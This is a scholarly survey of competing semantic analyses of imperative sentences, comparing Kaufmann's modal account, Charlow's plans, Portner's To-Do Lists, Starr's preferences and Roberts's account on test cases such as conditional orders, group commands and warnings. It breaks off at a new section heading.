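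A critic can weaken the first premise to require only that people can call the sentence true or false on some occasions. "You may not execute this peasant" passes this test and "close the door" still fails it. Kaufmann attributes the failure to the presuppositions of the imperative operator, which on this account restrict it to situations like the king's. Kaufmann and Kaufmann say that this makes the truth conditions "intuitively inaccessible to speakers". The explanation is coherent, but it makes the analysis harder to check. Semanticists normally test a theory by asking people whether a sentence is true in a given situation, and Kaufmann and Kaufmann acknowledge that nobody can test a theory of imperatives this way.

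The account might still seem to turn commands into assertions, because an accepted imperative adds its proposition to the common ground, just as an accepted assertion does. Kaufmann replies that asserting a proposition takes more than adding it to the common ground, and that Stalnaker said so himself. If a door slams during a conversation, everyone can take for granted that it slammed, although nobody asserted it.

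Kaufmann also supports the modal analysis by arguing that imperatives can answer questions. When a stranger asks "How do I get to Harlem?", "Take the A-train" is as good an answer as "You should take the A-train". If both replies express propositions, we can explain in the same way why each answers the question.

The philosopher Peter Geach thought that questions showed a difference in meaning between "close the door" and "you ought to close the door". He held that someone who asks for orders with "Am I to close the door?" can get only two answers, "close the door" and "don't close the door", while "Ought I to close the door?" has a third, that you may do either. Charlow (2013), in *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives*, is unconvinced, since "It's up to you" seems a perfectly good answer to "What am I to do?" He adds that even if Geach were right about the answers, only the questions would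 have to differ in meaning, and "close the door" could still mean the same as "you ought to close the door".

Kaufmann's argument from questions gives her only modest support, however, because someone who asks the way to Harlem can also get an answer from a pointing finger. That person learns something true or false from the gesture, but few people would say that pointing expresses a proposition in the way a sentence does.

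### Truth in the theory and the word "true"

Kaufmann can also say that her theory uses "true" in a technical sense, which Charlow distinguishes from the everyday sense in *The Meaning of Imperatives*. The everyday word doesn't apply to imperatives, since "It is true that eat your vegetables" isn't English. But semanticists also use "true" for a relation they define between sentences and worlds. They can stipulate that "eat your vegetables" is true in a world if and only if the addressee eats their vegetables in all the best worlds, much as physicists define "work" so that someone who stands still holding a heavy box does none.

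A definition like this is justified only by what it explains, such as the clash in "Shut the door, although you may leave it open". In *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives*, Charlow argues that we can't state the explanation using the modal analysis. To show that two sentences are inconsistent, we suppose that both are true and derive a contradiction. To show that the order "Go to your room" conflicts with permission to stay up, we would have to begin with "Suppose it is true that go to your room", which is ungrammatical. Charlow concludes that the analysis correctly sorts the consistent pairs from the inconsistent ones but doesn't explain the difference.

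That conclusion is too strong, because a semanticist can put the imperative in quotation marks. Suppose that "go to your room" and "you may stay up" are both true in some world, relative to the same rules. Then the child goes to their room in all the best worlds and stays up in at least one of them, which is impossible if going to one's room rules out staying up. Every step of this argument is grammatical. Charlow even insists, in a later paper on clause types, that theorists may use a technical language "unencumbered by the grammatical limitations of natural language", which is all Kaufmann needs here.

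### Can "close the door" have a probability?

Charlow's argument about thought is harder to answer. He thinks we can better test whether a sentence expresses a proposition by asking whether its meaning can have a probability than by asking whether people call it true or false. People call moral claims and sentences with "might" true or false, although many philosophers deny that these express propositions.

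Suppose a babysitter is 70 per cent sure that the house rules require the nursery door to be closed. The proposition expressed by "I must close the door" then has a probability of 0.7 for the babysitter. On Kaufmann's analysis, "close the door", said to the babysitter and interpreted relative to the same rules, expresses the same proposition, so it should also have a probability of 0.7. But Charlow thinks the imperative clearly doesn't have a probability.

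He says the same about desires. The babysitter might hope that the rules require a closed door, because that would be an excuse to shut out the noise. The babysitter might also just want the door closed, which is a desire for the prejacent to be true. Neither desire seems to have the content "close the door".

Kaufmann's explanation of why people can't call imperatives true doesn't help here. On that explanation, a speaker who issues a requirement isn't giving a report that others could dispute, but someone who is only thinking isn't issuing anything. The executioner can't tell the king "Yes, I may", but before the decree he can think it unlikely that the king will forbid the execution, and afterwards he can be glad that he may not carry it out. So a performative "may not" expresses a proposition that he can still have ordinary attitudes towards. If an imperative is like a performative modal,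 it isn't obvious why its proposition should be different.

A natural reply is that we can't report such a thought because "The babysitter thinks it likely that close the door" is ungrammatical. Charlow answers that the lack of a sentence to report a state of mind doesn't show that the state is impossible. The mathematics of probability doesn't depend on English grammar either, and it assigns a number to any sentence whose meaning is one of the propositions under consideration.

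The grammar also varies between languages. According to Kaufmann's survey, Turkish speakers can use imperatives under verbs of desire. But these sentences may not be counterexamples to Charlow. In speech reports, an embedded imperative doesn't add a second "should" to the one the verb already conveys. If verbs of desire work the same way, the Turkish sentences report a desire for the door to be closed, not a desire for closing it to be required.

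Kaufmann herself replies that Charlow makes two assumptions without independent support. The first is that a sentence's role in thought is primary. Charlow presents this approach as an alternative to semanticists' usual practice of starting from what a sentence does in conversation. The second is that a sentence's role in thought depends mainly on what it puts forward, and hardly at all on what it presupposes.

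She could develop the second point by arguing that an imperative presupposes that the speaker has perfect knowledge of what the relevant standard requires. Anyone with perfect knowledge would give the proposition the imperative expresses a probability of 0 or 1. A babysitter who is 70 per cent sure therefore isn't in a position to think "close the door", only "I probably have to close the door". This would explain why imperatives never have intermediate probabilities, even if they express propositions.

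However, presuppositions don't usually prevent people from assigning probabilities. A babysitter can be 70 per cent sure that the baby is asleep again, even though "again" presupposes that the baby was asleep before. Kaufmann would have to explain why the presuppositions of imperatives are different. She might point out that they concern the speaker's own knowledge and a choice somebody has to make, but that explanation still needs working out.

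Charlow's argument has a gap too. On Kaufmann's analysis the proposition does have a probability, 0.7, and the babysitter reports it with "I must close the door" because English doesn't allow an imperative after "it is likely that". To refute her, Charlow needs evidence about imperative thoughts that doesn't depend on how people react to imperative sentences, and it is hard to see where he could get it. He compares her position to Kratzer's stipulation that people's judgements of probability aren't about the propositions that conditionals express, which he and others have criticised. The comparison is fair in that both theories introduce a proposition and then have to explain why people's attitudes don't seem to be about it. This is a serious problem for Kaufmann's analysis, but it doesn't make the analysis contradictory.

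### If questions meant "might"

Even without these objections, imperatives could convey "must" propositions without meaning them. That was the point of Charlow's parody analysis, on which "Did Bobby eat his vegetables?" means that Bobby might have eaten them. He supports the parody with the same kinds of evidence that support the modal analysis of imperatives:

- **Use.** Someone who asks the question raises the possibility that Bobby ate his vegetables, just as someone who issues an imperative introduces a requirement.
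- **Inference.** A soldier asks, "If the weather is good, will we attack at dawn?" A meteorologist says that it will be good, and the soldier continues, "Ah, so, will we attack at dawn?"
- **Clashes.** "I know you're able to, but can you pass the salt?" is bad, even though the speaker is really making a request. Similarly, "Take the day off, although of course you may come in" is bad even when the boss is giving permission.

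Semanticists reject the parody because the proposition that Bobby might have eaten his vegetables fails to explain two facts about questions. Once people take up a question, they are supposed to work towards at least a partial answer, and a yes-or-no question itself determines what would count as a complete one. The usual theory, on which a question means a set of possible answers, explains both facts.

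Charlow therefore doesn't think the parody refutes the modal analysis of imperatives. An imperative typically introduces a requirement, and requirement is a modal notion, so a hidden "must" does explain what imperatives are for. He also thinks the clashes have different sources. Asking whether Sue is coming to the office after saying that she must be out of town is odd because asking normally suggests that the speaker doesn't know, whereas he takes "Shut the door, although you may leave it open" to be a real contradiction.

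But questions also suggest a reason for doubt. Semanticists don't think that questions mean propositions, largely because people use them to raise issues and not to supply information. People don't use imperatives to make assertions either, so imperatives probably don't mean propositions for the same reason. Charlow admits that the two considerations conflict. The modal analysis explains the role of imperatives well, but it gives them a kind of meaning that usually goes with making assertions.

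### Does the modal do any work?

The linguist Paul Portner, whose own analysis has no hidden modal, makes a related complaint. He wrote in 2007 that a modal with only performative uses "might as well not be called a modal at all". The performative part of its meaning would already explain everything. In the nursery, we could say that the speaker uses "close the door" to tell the babysitter to close it. Adding that the babysitter closes it in all the best worlds would explain nothing more.

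Charlow answers that Portner's complaint succeeds only if a theory without the modal can explain the contradictions and inferences involving imperatives, as well as how imperatives create requirements. If such a theory explained how "shut the door" creates a requirement but not why it contradicts "you may leave it open", the modal proposition would still be needed, even though nobody uses the imperative to report it.

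Slovenian relative clauses are also a problem for Portner. In the equivalent of "This is the wine that drink", the modal seems to help identify the wine, whatever else the speaker is doing with the sentence.

Portner also listed differences between imperatives and modal verbs. Isac, in *Imperatives Are Modal*, argues that these differences separate two larger classes of verb forms and don't show that imperatives lack a modal meaning. If Isac is right, there is one less reason to side with Portner, but that wouldn't show that the modal explains anything extra.

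### Imperatives as properties of plans

Charlow's own solution keeps the modal but denies that an imperative on its own expresses a proposition. It starts from sentences such as "To get into Manhattan, cross the Williamsburg Bridge." This gives the listener the same information as "To get into Manhattan, you must cross the Williamsburg Bridge", and that information can be true or false. The opening phrase supplies a goal, and relative to that goal crossing the bridge is necessary. "Cross the Williamsburg Bridge" by itself doesn't specify a goal. Kaufmann assumes that the context fills the gap with an ordering source. Charlow proposes that the meaning of the imperative leaves it open:

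"close the door" = λg. □f,g(you close the door)

Here f is the modal base and g is the ordering source, which Charlow takes to represent somebody's plan. The box is the same "must" as before. "λg" turns what follows into a function from a plan g to the proposition that you close the door in all the worlds best by that plan. An if-clause in the imperative further restricts the worlds the box ranges over.

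A predicate such as "bought milk" isn't true or false by itself, but it is true of some people and false of others. "Close the door" is likewise true of some plans and false of others, which is why Charlow says that imperatives express properties of plans. Unlike "close the door", which is a complete sentence, "bought milk" is incomplete unless the context makes clear who bought it.

In the version of the nursery example where all eight worlds are possible, suppose that the babysitter's plan is a list of things to bring about. In w1 the door is closed, the baby is asleep and nothing is broken. World w5 is the same except that the door is open.

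| Babysitter's plan | Best worlds | Does the plan require closing the door? |
|---|---|---|
| Baby asleep | w1, w2, w5, w6 | No |
| Baby asleep, nothing broken | w1, w5 | No |
| Baby asleep, nothing broken, door closed | w1 | Yes |

The imperative is true of only the last plan. When the parent says "close the door", the parent proposes making the imperative true of the babysitter's plan. A babysitter with the second plan can comply by adding "door closed" to the list.

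With the loud latch, that addition isn't enough, because w5 and w3 (where the door is closed and the baby is awake) are both best. To adopt a plan that requires closing the door, the babysitter has to drop the goal of keeping the baby asleep or rank it lower. Charlow's analysis specifies what the new plan has to be like, but not how the babysitter should arrive at it. He considers this an advantage over theories that build a specific revision of the plan into the imperative's meaning, because how to revise a plan rationally is a philosophical question, not one about what imperatives mean.

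The analysis also gives imperatives a role in thought. Charlow distinguishes two readings of "Bernie thinks Hillary should shut the door". On one, Bernie believes that some set of rules or preferences requires her to shut it. This is a belief in a proposition, and Bernie can hold it without caring about the rules. On the other, Bernie has a plan on which Hillary is to shut the door. Charlow says that Bernie then stands in a relation to the meaning of "Shut the door, Hillary", because Bernie's plan has the property that the imperative expresses. If Bernie utters the imperative and Hillary accepts it, she comes to have such a plan too. A property of plans isn't a proposition, so nobody can assign it a probability, which explains why nobody is 70 per cent sure of "close the door".

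Charlow's earlier *Practical Language* described imperatives as expressing states of mind about preferences and plans, rather than beliefs. But a theory that mentions only states of mind has trouble explaining contradictions. Someone can be determined to shut the door and also be willing to leave it open. Such a person may be irrational, but describing them involves no contradiction.

In *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives*, Charlow avoids this problem by treating a plan as an abstract list that ranks worlds. "Shut the door" is true of a plan only if the door is shut in all the worlds that are best by that plan. "You may leave it open" is true of a plan only if the door is open in at least one of those worlds. No plan can meet both conditions, regardless of anyone's mental state. The proof is the same as on the modal analysis because both analyses give "shut the door" the same truth condition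 once a plan is fixed.

Charlow gives up some of the simplicity of the modal analysis. "Close the door" no longer means the same as "you must close the door", and it is true or false only given a plan. He treats commands and suggestions as proposals about different parts of the addressee's plans, but he has to explain permissions separately, as indirect speech acts. "Get well soon!" also fits badly, since the speaker isn't proposing that the addressee plan to recover, and Charlow acknowledges that such wishes are exceptions.

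Charlow extends the analysis to conditional imperatives and to ones such as "Everyone take their seat", which he treats as a separate proposal about each person's plan. Extending it to the Slovenian "wine that drink" would take a further step that Kaufmann's analysis doesn't need. The relative clause has to be true or false of a wine, so the context would presumably have to supply a plan, which would turn the imperative back into a "must" proposition.

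The original objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to the plan analysis. When a stranger says "To get to Harlem, take the A-train", the sentence states a goal, so on Charlow's account it conveys a proposition that can be true or false. If the train doesn't stop in Harlem, "That's not true" should be a perfectly good reply. It may sound slightly better here than after "Close the door!", but most people would still say "No, that train doesn't stop there".

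## Non-modal analyses and the sentences that test them

In the plan analysis, Charlow gives up the claim that "close the door" is true or false but keeps the "must". Other theorists drop the "must" as well, or replace it with something weaker. Kaufmann (2022) quotes Kai von Fintel and the linguist Sabine Iatridou, who call proposals about imperatives "package deals of a denotational semantics and a dynamic pragmatics". A theorist has to state both what the sentence denotes and what changes when someone utters it, and can simplify one part by adding to the other.

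### Four alternatives

For Paul Portner, "close the door" denotes the property of closing the door, which only the addressee can have. When the addressee accepts the imperative, the property goes on their To-Do List. According to Charlow, Portner derives this from the general principle that a conversation keeps separate stores for propositions, questions and properties, and each sentence adds its meaning to the store of the matching type. The To-Do List ranks the worlds in the common ground, much as an ordering source would, by which of the listed properties the addressee has in each. A cooperative addressee tries to bring about a highly ranked world. So Portner still has best worlds, but they come from what speakers do with imperatives, not from a "must" in the sentence. To separate orders from suggestions, he divides the list into sections for obligations, desires and goals. He has also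 proposed separate lists for how the speaker and the addressee each see the addressee's commitments. "Take a seat" goes on the addressee's version if the intonation rises, as in an invitation, and on the speaker's version if it falls, as in an order.

Von Fintel and Iatridou argued in 2017 for a similarly thin meaning. William Starr writes in *A preference semantics for imperatives* (2020) that they agree with Portner that the meaning of an imperative contains nothing directive, but deny that uttering one always updates a To-Do List. One of their examples is the indifferent passenger's "Go left! Go right!", where a list containing both turns would be useless to the driver. Their proposal makes it easy to understand how one form can have so many uses, but it has to rely on context to explain why an imperative on its own nearly always tells someone to do something.

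Starr identifies the meaning of an imperative with the change it makes, an approach that semanticists call dynamic. The participants in a conversation share a ranking of alternatives as well as a body of information. "The door is closed" removes the worlds where the door is open. "Close the door" adds a preference for the worlds where the door is closed over those where it is open, without removing any. In the nursery model, it ranks the set w1 to w4 above the set w5 to w8. This explains what is wrong when a sergeant says "Clean that latrine!" and then "Don't clean that latrine!" Each alternative now ranks above the other, so the marine can't use the ranking to choose. On Portner's account, the two orders cancel out and leave no ranking. Starr points out that many conversations with nothing wrong with them also start without a ranking.

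Craige Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, combines a property like Portner's with a modal other than "must". "Close the door" denotes the property of closing the door in good time in all applicable circumstances, meaning future ones where the addressee can close it and doing so would serve the addressee's goals better than not doing so. An addressee who accepts the imperative adopts the goal of having this property, and because everyone can see that commitment, "you must close the door" becomes true. Roberts gives two reasons to think the modal is about the future and not about obligation. The first is that people add "will you?" to "Take out the garbage" and refuse with "No, I won't". The second is that "Don't go out" can't mean that there is no obligation to go out, as "You needn't go out" does. The second reason is weaker, because "You mustn't go out" can't mean that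 either. A separate argument that imperatives denote properties and not propositions is that "Unfortunately, you must go to bed" is fine but "Unfortunately, go to bed" isn't. Kaufmann can't explain this by calling imperatives performative, since "Unfortunately, I now pronounce you man and wife" is also fine.

### "Don't rob me. If you do, leave my phone"

Charlow tests Portner's analysis with something a victim might say to a robber: "Don't rob me. If you do, leave my phone." Most people would find nothing odd about it.

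On Portner's analysis, the order about the phone has to denote a property, presumably the property of leaving the phone if one robs the speaker. Charlow sees no way to understand this "if" except as a material conditional, which is false only when the if-clause is true and the rest is false. Here is who has each property:

| What the addressee does | Doesn't rob the speaker | Leaves the phone if they rob the speaker |
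|---|---|---|
| Robs nobody | yes | yes |
| Robs the speaker, leaves the phone | no | yes |
| Robs the speaker, takes the phone | no | no |

Anyone who obeys "Don't rob me" automatically obeys the order about the phone, so that order adds nothing. Speakers don't normally make a demand and then repeat part of it, which is why "Don't take my possessions. Don't take my phone" is odd. The robbery sequence should be just as odd.

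Portner could answer that the order about the phone still changes the ranking. If the list contains only "Don't rob me", the two kinds of robbery tie. Adding the order about the phone ranks the robber who leaves it above the one who takes it, which is what the victim wants. But "Don't take my phone" changes the ranking in the same way when it follows "Don't take my possessions". Before it is added, a thief who takes only a wallet ties with one who also takes the phone, and afterwards the first ranks higher. The change in ranking therefore can't explain why only one of the two sequences is acceptable. The only obvious difference between them is the if-clause, and its role in Portner's analysis is too small to explain the contrast.

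The modal analysis correctly predicts both sequences. Suppose the ordering source consists of the victim's wishes to lose nothing and to keep the phone. The best worlds contain no robbery, so "Don't rob me" is true. The if-clause then restricts the modal base to worlds with a robbery, and in the best of those the robber leaves the phone. The order about the phone is informative because it concerns worlds that "Don't rob me" doesn't rank against each other. "Don't take my phone", by contrast, follows from "Don't take my possessions", because if the thief takes nothing in the best worlds, the thief doesn't take the phone in them either.

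The material conditional also makes some contradictory orders compatible. Charlow considers "If Billy falls in, throw him a life preserver" and "If Billy falls in, do not throw him a life preserver". If both conditionals are material, anyone can satisfy both if Billy stays out of the water. But nobody could use the pair as a plan for what to do if he falls in. On the modal analysis the orders contradict each other, since Billy can't get a life preserver both in all of the best worlds where he falls in and in none of them.

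Von Fintel and Iatridou's proposal has these problems too, to the extent that it shares Portner's denotation. One repair, which Starr attributes to an earlier paper of Charlow's, is to give the addressee a different To-Do List for each kind of situation. "Leave my phone" then goes only on the lists for situations with a robbery. Starr objects that this doesn't work for "If Chris tries to leave, I'll distract him and you close the door!", where the if-clause applies to a statement and an order together. The speaker's statement about distracting Chris can't go on a To-Do List.

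Roberts replies that the if-clause belongs only to "I'll distract him", and that the hearer carries the condition over to the order. Linguists call this modal subordination. In "A wolf might wander in. It would eat you", the hearer similarly understands that the wolf would eat you if it wandered in. But this reply requires the imperative to contain a modal that can pick up the condition, so Portner can't use it.

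Starr's and Roberts's own analyses handle the robber example more easily. Starr's ranking compares sets of worlds, so it can place robberies where the robber leaves the phone above those where the robber takes it, without ranking worlds where there is no robbery. Charlow grants that a dynamic account of this kind is well suited to conditional imperatives. He notes that Portner has also considered such an account, but Charlow thinks adopting it would mean giving up the idea that an imperative simply denotes a property.

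Roberts, like Kaufmann, adds the if-clause to the modal base. But the definition of applicable circumstances refers to the addressee's goals, which has an awkward consequence here. If a robber would much rather have the phone, leaving it doesn't serve the robber's goals in any circumstance. There are then no applicable circumstances, so the robber trivially has the property of leaving the phone in all of them. Roberts could say that a robber who accepts the order acquires a goal that leaving the phone would serve. That helps with robbers who accept the order, but the order should also have a nontrivial meaning for those who don't.

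### The umbrella and the sunglasses

The day before an outing, a friend says, "If it's going to rain, take the umbrella but leave the sunglasses," and gives the opposite instruction for dry weather. The next morning the forecast is still unclear, and the friend says, "Bring both." Charlow finds these instructions perfectly coherent together, and the friend doesn't seem to have changed their mind. If it later starts to look like rain, the earlier advice for rain still applies.

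On the material reading, nobody can follow all three instructions. It will either rain or stay dry, and each conditional then tells the addressee to leave something behind. The To-Do List doesn't even favour taking both:

| World | Obeys the rain instruction | Obeys the dry instruction | Obeys "Bring both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella only | yes | yes | no |
| Rain, both | no | yes | yes |
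| Dry, sunglasses only | yes | yes | no |
| Dry, both | yes | no | yes |

Each of these four worlds satisfies two instructions, and none satisfies all the instructions that another does plus an extra one. All four are therefore among the best worlds, and in two of them the addressee leaves something at home.

Charlow says that the modal analysis gets the right result directly, because modals are known to be sensitive to information. Modals are, but Kratzer's original account of them doesn't predict this. Suppose the addressee wants to have whatever the weather calls for and to carry nothing unnecessary. If the modal base includes both rainy and dry worlds, the best worlds are the rainy ones where the addressee has only the umbrella and the dry ones where the addressee has only the sunglasses. The addressee takes both in none of these worlds, so the account makes "Bring both" false. The case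 of the hotel guest who should stay put during a fire raises the same problem.

Fixing this requires a ranking that depends on what the addressee knows. One suitable rule is to make sure you have what you need and carry nothing beyond that. An addressee who knows it will rain needs only the umbrella, one who knows it will stay dry needs only the sunglasses, and one who doesn't know needs both. All three instructions are now true, because the if-clauses change the information that the rule applies to.

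"Must" and "should" need this repair anyway. "If it's going to rain, you should leave the sunglasses" is compatible with "You should bring both", and nobody who accepts both sentences concludes that it won't rain. We do draw that conclusion from an ordinary conditional, such as "If it's going to rain, the match is off", together with "The match isn't off". The modal analysis therefore explains why the imperatives behave like the "should" sentences, but it relies on another theory to explain the "should" sentences themselves.

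Roberts's definition seems to need the same repair, since it also compares outcomes without considering how likely they are. It is less clear whether Starr's account does. In one of Starr's examples, a parent says, "Take out the trash or wash the dishes!", and the child finds the bin empty and now has to wash the dishes. Starr's ranking handles this because the new information removes an option. But in the umbrella case both options remain, and the difficulty is choosing between them without knowing the weather. Charlow is generally optimistic about dynamic accounts, and that extends to this example, but a theory still needs a rule that turns three preferences into one decision under uncertainty.

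### "Everyone take your seat"

A teacher who says "Everyone take your seat" wants each pupil to sit in their own seat. Suppose the pupils are Ann and Ben. Once Ann sits down, she has done her part, even if Ben is still standing.

Charlow considers three ways for Portner to get this result. One is to put the property of taking one's own seat on each pupil's list. That gives the right obligations, but "everyone" then contributes nothing to the property and only indicates whose lists to update. The name in "Bernie, take your seat" can work this way because it only serves to get Bernie's attention, but "everyone" also determines whose seat each pupil should take.

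Portner could instead keep "everyone" in the property, making it the property of being such that everyone takes their seat. But Ann could have this property only if Ben sat down too, so with it on her list, she would have to make sure that he did. Finally, Portner could introduce a single list for the whole class. Orchestras need something like this, because no musician can obey "Play Beethoven's Fifth" alone. But a class doesn't take a seat as a group, and there is no single seat for it to take.

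The modal analysis looks better, because "Everyone must take their seat" already describes a separate obligation for each pupil. Charlow objects to the next step, where the speaker endorses the ordering source as a guide for the addressees' decisions. That ordering source most plausibly includes the proposition that everyone takes their seat, so if Ann uses it to decide what to do, she should again make sure that Ben sits down. Charlow allows that Kaufmann might find a way around this.

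The decision problem may provide one. In Kaufmann and Kaufmann's version, the standard has to settle the addressee's own decision. If Ann is deciding only whether to sit or stand, Ben's behaviour isn't one of her alternatives. The analysis would then need a separate decision problem for each pupil. This comes close to Charlow's proposal that the teacher makes a separate suggestion about each pupil's plan.

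Roberts thinks Charlow has misjudged the obligations. For Roberts, "Nobody move!" denotes the property of being an addressee such that, in all applicable circumstances, no addressee moves, so each person's property does depend on what the others do. Roberts defends this with examples where people share responsibility. If a speaker tells twenty people "Four of you lift this piano!" and one of the lifters drops out, somebody else should step in. If a diner calls "Somebody clean up this mess!", the head waiter doesn't have to do the cleaning but should see that it gets done. What each person must do depends on the situation, and for "Nobody move!" it is enough to stand still.

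These examples show that some orders to groups create shared responsibilities, but "Everyone take your seat" isn't obviously one of them. If Ben refuses to sit, Ann lacks the property that the teacher's order denotes, although she has done everything the teacher could expect of her. Roberts has to add that Ann only needed to contribute her share.

Roberts also has a good argument against Charlow's solution, which gives "everyone" scope over the act of directing. In a report of an order, such as "Steve demands no-one move your baggage or touch his", the speaker isn't directing anybody, so there is no act of directing for "no-one" to have scope over.

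The basic form of Starr's analysis doesn't settle the matter because it uses propositional logic, which cannot represent "everyone". It could treat "everyone takes their seat" as a single proposition and rank the worlds where that is true above the others, but this wouldn't determine which pupil has to do what.

### "Drink another beer and you'll lose your lunch"

The modal analysis does least well with warnings. "Drink another beer and you'll lose your lunch" means that the addressee will be sick if they drink another beer, and doesn't require them to drink one. But if "drink another beer" contains a hidden "must", the first half should mean that they must drink one. Treating it as an if-clause doesn't help, since "If you must drink another beer, you'll lose your lunch" isn't what the speaker means either. Without the "must", the first half can contribute just the idea of the addressee drinking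 another beer. Charlow reports that von Fintel and Iatridou take this to show that imperatives have a minimal meaning like the one Portner proposes.

Not all such sentences are warnings. Starr, in *Conjoining imperatives and declaratives*, distinguishes three kinds by asking how the speaker could continue:

| Sentence | "So don't" | "But don't" |
|---|---|---|
| "Make tortillas and I'll make chile" | bad | bad |
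| "Screw up the tortillas and I'll rub a chile in your eye" | good | bad |
| "Make tortillas and you'll need flour" | bad | good |

The speaker is asking for tortillas only in the sentence with the offer to make chile, which is also the only one of the three where "please" sounds natural.

Kaufmann replies by separating the requests from the other two kinds of sentence. In "Make tortillas and I'll make chile", "and" has its usual meaning, and the hearer understands "I'll make chile" as applying to worlds where the addressee makes tortillas, by modal subordination. In the other two kinds, a different "and" turns the first half into a condition. Some declarative sentences seem to require this second "and" too. Someone who says "You drink another can of beer and I'm leaving" isn't asserting that the addressee will drink another can. So declaratives also lose their normal force in this position,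 which makes it less surprising that imperatives do. Starr cites an experiment by Scontras and Gibson that supports the division. Adding an emphatic "do" or an explicit subject made the conditional sentences much less acceptable, but not the requests.

This reply partly explains the loss of directive force, but what happens to the "must" still needs explaining. Von Fintel and Iatridou also object to Kaufmann's treatment of the requests. "Invest in this company and you will become rich" is fine, but "You must invest in this company and you will become rich" isn't. If the imperative meant "you must invest", the two should be equally good. They also compare "Don't park there! You'll be towed" with "Don't park there and you'll be towed". The first can mean that the hearer will be towed if they do park there. Adding "and" makes this reading impossible, and Kaufmann needs to explain why modal subordination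 can't produce it there.

Starr answers both objections. An explicit "must" is sometimes fine, as in "You must contact your superior and she will explain your next mission." It sounds bad in the investment example because "you must invest" draws attention to the requirement, and being required to invest doesn't make anyone rich. The imperative draws attention only to the investing. Adding "as a result" makes the difference clearer. "Invest in this company and, as a result, you will become rich" is good, while the version with "must" suggests that the requirement itself produces the money. Starr answers the parking objection by pointing out that "and" prevents similar readings elsewhere. In "Few congressmen admire Kennedy. They think he's incompetent", "they" can refer to the congressmen who don't admire him, but it can't if "and" joins the two sentences.

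Starr's defence of the division conflicts with Kaufmann's analysis, because it depends on imperatives not being modals. Starr supports this claim with another contrast. "Usually, you must contact your superior" is fine, because it means that the requirement usually holds, but "Usually, contact your superior" is bad, apparently because the imperative provides no requirement for "usually" to apply to. A defender of the modal analysis could reply that the "must" in an imperative is less accessible to the rest of the sentence than a pronounced one, but that would make it less like the pronounced "must" than the analysis originally suggested.

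On Starr's own account, the conditional "and" lets an imperative introduce a possibility without adding a preference. "Drink another beer" directs attention to the worlds where the addressee does so, and "you'll lose your lunch" is a claim about those worlds. Suppose nothing else will make the addressee sick. Before the warning, they might drink and be sick, drink and be fine, or not drink and be fine. Everyone already prefers the addressee to be fine. The warning removes the world where they drink and are fine, so the existing preference now favours not drinking, and the speaker can continue with "So don't drink another beer".

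In *Imperatives Under Coordination*, Keshet and Medeiros (2019) defend the opposite view, that the imperative keeps its directive force even in warnings. When Mowbray says "Take honor from me, and my life is done" in Shakespeare's *Richard II*, he is asking the king not to take his honour. Keshet and Medeiros propose that the imperative operator applies to the whole sentence in such cases. Starr describes a version in which the operator treats the first half as a condition and the second half as the main claim. This avoids the unwanted reading "you must drink another beer" without giving "and" a second meaning.

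Keshet and Medeiros tested this with 69 participants, who rated sentences in context on a five-point scale. In one context, a driver has just arrived and can't see her friend. She says "Still be upstairs right now and I'm leaving without you", but the friend can't change where she already is. In another, the driver calls in the morning to tell her friend to be ready on time, and says "Still be upstairs when I pull up tonight and I'll leave without you". Participants rated the imperatives about 0.46 points higher when the addressee could act on them. The context made no significant difference to the ratings of declarative versions, such as "You're still upstairs right now and I'm leaving without you". Participants rated the declaratives about 0.46 points higher than the imperatives in contexts where the addressee could do nothing.

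So the imperative contributes something that a declarative lacks, which is a problem for anyone who treats the first half as only a description. But the experiment doesn't show that this contribution is "must". It may be only a requirement that the verb describe something in the future, as Roberts's analysis would lead us to expect, though an example from Keshet and Medeiros makes this less likely. A bank robber warns an accomplice with a sentence that begins "Be on even one frame of the surveillance tape" and ends by saying that the police will come after him. The tape already exists, so the accomplice can't change whether he is on it, but he can still leave town. The example wasn't part of the experiment, but if other speakers agree that it is natural, what matters is whether the hearer can get a useful instruction from it.

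Charlow is inclined to agree, at least in part, with von Fintel and Iatridou about what an imperative contributes to a larger sentence, but he thinks a complete imperative uttered on its own could still convey something modal. This would allow for both warnings and the similarities between orders and "must" sentences. However, it would mean giving up Kaufmann's claim that every imperative contains the operator, and it is hard to reconcile with Slovenian relative clauses such as "wine that drink", which seem to need the "must". Perhaps the two constructions use the verb form differently, but a theory would have to explain how.

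### Joining an order to a statement

Some sentences combine an imperative and a declarative without any conditional meaning. A cook might say, "I'll make the chile and you make the tortillas!" The cook can't then take back either half, and reversing them doesn't change the meaning. Starr argues that such sentences are ordinary conjunctions and distinguish the rival analyses more sharply than the warnings do.

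The modal analysis can handle this sentence by joining the proposition that the cook will make the chile to the proposition that the addressee must make the tortillas. For Portner, the sentence contains a proposition and a property. He could treat the pair as its meaning and add a rule that sends the proposition to the common ground and the property to the To-Do List. But "or" can also join an imperative to a declarative. Suppose two friends can afford all but one of the books they want, and one says, "Put back *Waverly* or I'll put back *Naked Lunch*. I don't care which." The rule must not carry out both updates for this sentence. Since speakers can also embed "and" and "or" in each other, the rule has to calculate the effect of the whole sentence from the effects of its parts. Starr argues that Portner would then have accepted a dynamic semantics.

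Roberts disagrees and thinks such sentences propose joint plans for solving a single problem, such as which book to put back. On this view, "and" and "or" connect the steps of a plan rather than combining the meanings of two clauses. Roberts imagines a speaker who spends several sentences dividing up the shopping with a roommate, sees that the roommate looks overwhelmed, and starts again with "Or stay home and finish your work here." That "or" introduces an alternative to the whole earlier plan, so no rule for combining clauses within a sentence could explain it. This shows that "or" can work this way between sentences, but not that it does so in the book sale example, where an ordinary rule for combining clauses would do.

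The table shows where each analysis gets its results. Von Fintel and Iatridou's analysis is in the same row as Portner's because it puts about as little into the denotation of imperatives, although it leaves more to context.

| Analysis | Robber's phone | Umbrella and sunglasses | "Everyone take your seat" | "Drink another beer…" | Chile and tortillas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal analysis | Semantics | Semantics, if the ranking depends on information | Semantics for "everyone", added pragmatics for who must do what | Semantics, with a second "and" or an operator over the whole sentence | Semantics |
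| Portner; von Fintel and Iatridou | Not at all | Not at all | Added pragmatics | Semantics, with a conditional "and" | Added pragmatics, which Starr thinks can't work |
| Starr | Semantics | Open | Not at all in the basic version | Semantics, with a second "and" | Semantics |
| Roberts | Semantics, except for unwilling robbers | Semantics, with the same repair as the modal analysis | Added pragmatics | Open | Added pragmatics |

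## Which possible worlds count as compliance

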